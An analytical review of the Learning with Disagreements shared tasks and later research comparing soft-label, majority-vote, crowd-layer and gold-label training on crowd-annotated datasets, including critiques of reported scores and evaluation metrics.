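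The crowd layer's 0.443 is weak evidence about the method in general. UoR trained that version for 400 epochs in batches of 64, but trained the majority-label version on a much shorter schedule in batches of 1,000, so the crowd layer was not the only difference between them. And in the survey, the crowd layer had some of its best results on CIFAR-10H.

### Why UoR's other systems did badly

For the tweets and Phrase Detectives, UoR used BERT, a language model trained on a large amount of text, and added a crowd layer. Adapting such a model to a new task (fine-tuning) usually takes a few epochs, but Osei-Brefo and colleagues ran only one because they lacked resources. The hard scores were 0.125 and 0.474, far below the baselines.

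The crowd layer probably did not cause the poor hard scores. UoR also fine-tuned BERT on majority labels without it, and the hard scores were identical to four decimal places, 0.1254 on the tweets and 0.4739 on Phrase Detectives. The soft scores differed, so UoR had not entered the same predictions twice. Osei-Brefo and colleagues noticed the match on the tweets and left it for further investigation.

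A likely explanation is that all four models gave the same answer to every item. If a class makes up a share p of the gold labels and a model always chooses it, its precision is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Every other class has an F1 of zero. Weighting by class size gives

hard score = 2p² / (1 + p)

A score of 0.1254 corresponds to a p of about 0.28, and the survey reports that nouns are 27.7% of the words in the tweet data. On Phrase Detectives, 0.4739 corresponds to a p of 0.62, a plausible share for the more common of two answers. The soft scores also fit this explanation. On the tweets they were 2.26 and 2.33, not much better than the 2.48 of a uniform guess, and on Phrase Detectives they were 0.70 and 0.83, both worse than a uniform guess. The explanation is inferred from the scores because UoR's paper does not include the predictions, but it would explain why the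 crowd layer made no difference to the hard score.

Training for one epoch may not be the whole reason, since the Phrase Detectives training set has almost 87,000 phrases and even a single pass gives a model many chances to learn. UoR's input format may also have hurt performance. They gave BERT the document followed by the phrase, without marking where the phrase appeared in the document. In their example of the cat, the rat and the dog, the two mentions of the cat produce the same input apart from a capital letter, although only the first is new. The documents also average about 750 words, while standard BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces, so many of them were probably cut short.

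On LabelMe, UoR's crowd layer did work, with a hard score of 0.784 and a soft score of 1.769. It was 2.2 points below the organisers' majority-voting baseline on the hard score but far better on the soft score. Uma and colleagues had not expected the low hard score, because the crowd layer had always beaten majority voting in earlier experiments. One possible reason is that UoR's network was large enough, and trained for long enough, to start memorising the workers' mistakes. The organisers call the system an extension of the base model, which has one hidden layer, but Osei-Brefo and colleagues describe four hidden layers trained for 400 epochs.

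Osei-Brefo and colleagues present LabelMe as a large success for the crowd layer, because their majority-voting baseline scored only 0.045. They attribute the difference to the layer's ability to correct annotators' errors. But the organisers reached 0.806 with majority labels, so something other than annotators' errors must have made UoR's baseline fail. A constant answer would score about 0.045 if its class made up 16% of the images, which is a believable share for one of eight kinds of scene. UoR's baseline for the tweets looks mislabelled. They list it as majority voting, but its scores of 0.763 and 1.088 are close to the organisers' results for soft loss and far from the majority-voting soft score of 2.263.

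There are conflicting accounts of the humour entry. Uma and colleagues write that UoR submitted predictions from the unmodified base model, while Osei-Brefo and colleagues say they left the dataset out of their work for lack of time. If the predictions came from the base model, they should have scored about the same as the organisers' run. UoR's hard score was fairly close to the organisers', at 0.513 against 0.557, but its soft score was 3.697 against 0.728. The organisers suspect a technical fault, possibly that UoR uploaded all-or-nothing answers instead of probabilities. Cross-entropy penalises such answers heavily whenever some workers chose the other joke.

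All-or-nothing answers would explain a very bad soft score, but they may not fully explain UoR's 3.697. If every answer was all-or-nothing and the competition replaced zeros with 10⁻¹², as the survey did, that score would mean that only 13% of the votes went against UoR's answers, which is hard to believe when its hard score was close to chance. Either the competition's scoring gave zeros a smaller penalty, or only some of the answers were all-or-nothing.

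## How the finding held up in larger comparisons and later editions

The organisers compared soft-loss training with majority voting but did not train any model on gold labels, so their results do not show whether a crowd's votes can replace expert labels or add anything to them. Uma and colleagues addressed both questions in their December 2021 survey. They tested 17 training methods on six datasets, four of them from the shared task, and averaged 30 runs of each method, or 10 for the slower models.

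The two extra datasets are small. In one, annotators decided whether each of 975 sentences from medical abstracts states that one thing causes another. In the other, they read 800 pairs of short texts and decided whether the second text in each pair follows from the first. The table gives the F1 score (out of 100, higher is better) and then the cross-entropy (lower is better).

| Dataset | Gold labels | Majority voting | Soft loss | Repeated labelling | Gold and soft labels |
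|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 88.99 / 3.346 | 76.86 / 2.583 | 78.92 / 1.279 | 78.21 / 1.787 | 90.06 / 1.382 |
| Phrase Detectives | – | 90.55 / 0.397 | 92.84 / 0.265 | 92.00 / 0.359 | 92.92 / 0.618 |
| LabelMe | 97.18 / 5.159 | 79.52 / 3.065 | 84.09 / 1.638 | 82.96 / 2.572 | 96.82 / 1.642 |
| CIFAR-10H | 65.54 / 2.607 | 65.13 / 2.627 | 66.45 / 1.109 | 68.36 / 1.062 | 62.34 / 4.032 |
| Medical causes | 84.46 / 0.574 | 65.24 / 0.522 | 66.44 / 0.309 | 67.19 / 0.310 | 84.87 / 0.569 |
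| Does it follow? | 61.28 / 0.771 | 60.63 / 0.785 | 60.43 / 0.742 | 58.66 / 0.669 | 61.13 / 0.786 |

Phrase Detectives has no gold labels for training, so the last column uses the most probable label according to MACE instead. The soft-loss column reports a version trained to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is cross-entropy minus the entropy of the soft label. Training does not change that entropy, so minimising cross-entropy should produce the same model, and the two versions had very similar results.

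Soft-loss training again did better than majority voting. Its cross-entropy was lower on all six datasets and its F1 was higher on five, with a negligible difference on the sixth ("Does it follow?"). The repeated runs also give a better idea of the size of the gains. On the tweets, the gain was 1.4 points in the competition, which could have been chance, and 2.1 points in the survey, where the accuracy of soft-loss models varied by only about 0.3 points between runs. On CIFAR-10H, the gain fell from 5.2 points to 1.3, and results varied by about one point between runs. The survey divided the images differently, but the competition's large gain on this dataset was probably at least partly luck.

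### What gold labels change

Models trained on gold labels beat models trained on votes with a soft loss by 10 F1 points on the tweets, 13 on LabelMe and 18 on the medical sentences. One reason is that the experts who supplied the gold labels also supplied the test answers, so a model trained on their labels learns their conventions, such as tagging "my" as a determiner.

Uma and colleagues argue that the gold labels in LabelMe reflect the experts' biases and not an objective truth, because the categories overlap. But the experts must have followed a fairly consistent rule, even if the crowd did not share it, because a network could hardly reach 97 if they had chosen at random between "street" and "inside city".

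The order is reversed on cross-entropy. Training on gold labels scored 3.346 on the tweets and 5.159 on LabelMe, both worse than a uniform guess, because it makes a model very confident in answers that many annotators did not give.

CIFAR-10H is the one dataset where votes alone clearly beat gold labels on both scores. The best F1 there came from repeated labelling, which Sheng and colleagues proposed in 2008. This method turns every vote into a separate training example. If three workers call an image a cat and two call it a deer, the network gets the image three times with the label "cat" and twice with "deer". With n(k) votes for class k and n votes in total, the penalties for the image add up to

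−Σ n(k) · log q(k) = n · [−Σ (n(k)/n) · log q(k)]

The part in square brackets is the cross-entropy between the proportions of the votes and the model's prediction. Repeated labelling is therefore the same as soft-loss training on proportions, except that items with more votes count for more. In CIFAR-10H every image has about 50 votes, so both methods train the model towards practically the same target. The 1.9-point difference between their results probably comes from a detail of training, such as larger updates when the penalty is 50 times as large. Soft loss's 0.9-point lead over gold labels, which Uma and colleagues found statistically significant, is a fairer estimate of how much the votes themselves help.

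The formula also shows why repeated labelling suits the tweets less well, since the few words that nearly every worker labelled get most of the weight. On LabelMe, its poor cross-entropy has more to do with the scoring, which uses softmax labels that only the soft-loss model was trained on.

### Using gold and soft labels together

The last column of the table covers multi-task learning, which Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2021. The network has a shared body and two output layers, one that learns the gold label and one that learns the soft label. Training minimises the sum of their penalties, so the shared body has to be useful for both.

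On the tweets, multi-task learning produced the best F1 of all the methods, a statistically significant gain of about one point over gold labels alone, and a cross-entropy close to that of soft loss. On LabelMe, it was nearly as good as the best method on each score, but on CIFAR-10H it was the worst on both. Uma and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10H votes agree too closely with the gold labels to add information, though that would explain only why the method did not help, not why it made the results worse.

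Plank's 2014 method, which reduces the penalty for errors that people also make, was less successful. Its F1 on the tweets was 89.18, not significantly different from gold training's 88.99, and its cross-entropy was 3.432, significantly worse than gold training's. The worse cross-entropy is to be expected, since the method still rewards certainty about the gold label even though it penalizes some errors less. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard had originally estimated the confusion probabilities from two trained annotators, whereas Uma and colleagues estimated them from the crowd. They suggest there may be a better way to extend the method to many annotators.

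Uma and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on both the dataset and the score. For a large dataset with many votes per item from reliable annotators, they recommend training on soft labels alone. Otherwise they recommend combining soft labels with gold labels. The first recommendation rests almost entirely on CIFAR-10H, the only one of the six datasets that fully meets those conditions.

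### Noise or real ambiguity

Different causes of disagreement may explain these differences between datasets. MACE and the crowd layer treat disagreement as noise around one true answer, which suits Phrase Detectives, where MACE recovers nearly all the gold labels. Training on only MACE's most probable label gave an F1 of 92.87, while the best version of soft loss gave 92.88, so including the remaining uncertainty made almost no difference to the hard score.

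Estimating the workers' reliability hardly helps on the tweets, so real ambiguity is a more plausible explanation for the disagreement there. Plank's earlier work with linguists supports this explanation. The gain from adding soft labels to gold ones also supports it, because it suggests that the votes contained useful information the gold labels lacked. That gain is not conclusive evidence, though, because label smoothing might have helped as much.

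Uma and colleagues also tested whether models' predictions are more uncertain on the items where annotators disagree, by correlating the entropy of each model's predictions with the entropy of the soft labels. The best correlation was 0.66 on the tweets but only 0.08 on Phrase Detectives, which looks like strong support for treating disagreement as ambiguity in the tweets and as noise in Phrase Detectives.

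But the way the organisers made the soft labels could produce much of this contrast. With softmax, a word with 177 votes has an entropy of almost zero, while a word with five votes has a noticeably higher entropy even if all five agree. Nouns have 80% of the votes in the tweet data but make up only 28% of the words, so nearly all of the heavily labelled words must be nouns. A model could get a fair correlation just by being more certain about nouns. On Phrase Detectives, MACE had removed most of the disagreement before anyone calculated the correlation.

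### Plank's case for "variation"

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed "human label variation" as a common term for cases where annotators choose different labels and each is plausible. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Her term covers ambiguous items, subjective judgements and questions with several correct answers, but excludes errors such as slips of attention. This makes it important to distinguish errors from variation, and she notes that researchers had largely overlooked existing work on detecting annotation errors.

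Plank judged that learning directly from unaggregated labels had so far shown more promise in vision than in language, and added that evidence was scarce. She based this on the survey, where the advantage in vision comes from CIFAR-10H alone. On LabelMe, which is also a vision dataset, training on gold labels worked much better. The number and quality of the votes may therefore matter more than whether the items are pictures or words. Plank left open which properties make a task suitable for which method.

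Plank wrote that most papers introducing methods for learning from variation still scored them against gold labels, and one of her two examples was the multi-task paper she had written with Fornaciari and others. Under such a score, a model gets no credit for learning to reproduce a range of opinions. She asked researchers to report soft scores as well and to release the labels of individual annotators, if only for a small part of a dataset. She also suggested, but did not test, that a model might need fewer items with such labels because each item carries more information.

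### The 2023 edition

For the second edition of the competition, Leonardelli and colleagues used only text and a very simple baseline that gave every item the most frequent class. They suspected that the strong baselines of 2021 had put entrants off, or that too few groups had expertise in both language and images. They chose questions for which a single correct answer is hard to defend, such as whether a message is hateful, sexist, abusive or offensive. For the same reason, they ranked systems by cross-entropy and reported F1 only as extra information. Plank is seventh of the competition report's nine authors, who do not state their individual roles.

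One of the four datasets has 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people labelled them for hate speech. Whenever the two groups split completely, all three immigrants labelled the tweet as hate speech and none of the others did. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern, and the tweets need not be ambiguous to explain it. People with different experiences judged the same words differently, a cause of disagreement that hardly arises in tagging words or recognising cats.

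More than 130 groups registered, and 29 or 30 submitted predictions (the report gives both numbers). The ranking is poor evidence for or against any training method. The top two teams used soft-loss training, but so did some of the worst. The teams also used different language models and different extra information, and the seven best teams did not write papers about their systems. One team that ignored disagreement in training came 13th on F1 and 19th on cross-entropy. This single case fits the pattern one would expect from the 2021 results.

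Leonardelli and colleagues also checked the 14 best systems on items where annotators were almost evenly divided, and found that the systems' top label was wrong 46% of the time. This is hard to call a failure, because nearly half the annotators of each such item chose the "wrong" label too.

### The 2025 edition

The third edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, dropped the hard score. Its four datasets cover sarcasm, irony in nine languages, paraphrases, and whether one text follows from another. Plank is tenth of the paper's eleven authors, and had created the last of these datasets with Leon Weber-Genzel and others in 2024. They designed it to separate labelling errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their choices, then judged whether each label and explanation was valid. The competition used only the first round of labels, so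 it did not test whether systems could tell errors from variation.

For sarcasm and paraphrases, annotators gave ratings on a scale, and cross-entropy ignores how far apart two ratings are. Suppose everyone rates a reply 5 for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6. One model gives a probability of 0.9 to a rating of 4, another gives 0.9 to a rating of 1, and both give the remaining 0.1 to a rating of 5. They have the same cross-entropy, although the first model is much closer. For ratings, the organisers therefore switched to the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each bit of misplaced probability by how far it would have to move along the scale. The first model's distance is 0.9 and the second's is 3.6.

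For the other two datasets, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which is based on the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If the soft label is 60/40 and the prediction is 99/1, this sum is 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78. Unlike cross-entropy, both distances are always zero for a perfect prediction. They cited 2024 work by Giulia Rizzi and others, which found that cross-entropy sometimes behaves counterintuitively.

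Entrants could also predict how each annotator would label an item. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and the top two in both tasks used large language models. Opt-ICL, which came first, used a model trained on more than 40 datasets with human disagreement and then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, it put as many of that person's earlier labels as possible into the prompt. DeMeVa, which came second, used ten examples per annotator. The top three teams all predicted each annotator's labels first and then combined those predictions into a distribution.

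The third-placed team, twinhter, beat the large language models at predicting individual annotators' judgements on both small datasets, where the same four people had labelled everything. It came first on both with a much smaller BERT model, trained on pairs of a text and an annotator. On irony, only Opt-ICL predicted individual judgements significantly better than a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer, with an error rate of 28.9% against the baseline's 31.6%. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so these results do not show whether a system could predict the judgements of people it had no examples from.

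The success of these systems supports keeping each annotator's labels and even recording who gave them, which a soft label does not do. But nobody ran the same systems on majority labels, so the 2025 edition does not repeat the 2021 comparison.

### Later tests of the training methods

Other researchers have made that comparison more directly. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, the broadest of these studies, covers 14 training methods, six datasets and six measures of success. In an early version from 2025, Kurniawan and colleagues reported that training on either separate annotations or soft labels often gave the best results across measures. This agrees with the 2021 finding, and "often" is consistent with the differences between datasets that the survey had found. The final version, published in *Computational Linguistics* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026), adds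 measures based on fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong to several classes to different degrees, and also uses these measures as training targets.

An image-labelling study, *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), also found that a model trained on soft labels beat one trained on aggregated labels on accuracy and nearly all the soft measures. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (2026), by the same team as the 14-method study, examined fairness instead. In some configurations, methods that use label variation made models fairer than majority labels did, even without any step designed to reduce bias.

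These comparisons do not show why soft labels help. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) pointed out that collecting new votes can also correct wrong labels. If a model trained on the new soft labels beats one trained on the old labels, the corrections may be the reason. They had 480 people relabel handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, along with a set of artificial, deliberately ambiguous digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, the annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers then trained three small networks on the old labels, the new soft labels and the new majority labels. The new soft and majority labels have the same most probable class, so any difference in results between them must come from the softness of the labels.

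The most common answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST images and a third of the artificial ones. Soft labels still outperformed the new majority labels. On MNIST images that annotators disagreed on, they raised accuracy from 58.0% to 58.9% in the simplest network and from 69.8% to 73.7% in the best one, scored against the original labels. Pavlovic and colleagues consider this gain less important than two other effects: the models' probabilities matched people's uncertainty better on difficult images, and results varied less between training runs.

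The competition's own comparisons already avoided this problem because the majority and soft labels had the same most probable class, except on Phrase Detectives, where MACE corrected some labels. The new experiment does not show whether ordinary label smoothing would help as much as human votes, because it did not include training on smoothed majority labels. Networks trained on the model-generated soft labels that came with the artificial digits failed to match human uncertainty. But those labels often gave the highest probability to a different digit from the one people chose, so this result is not a substitute for a test of smoothing.
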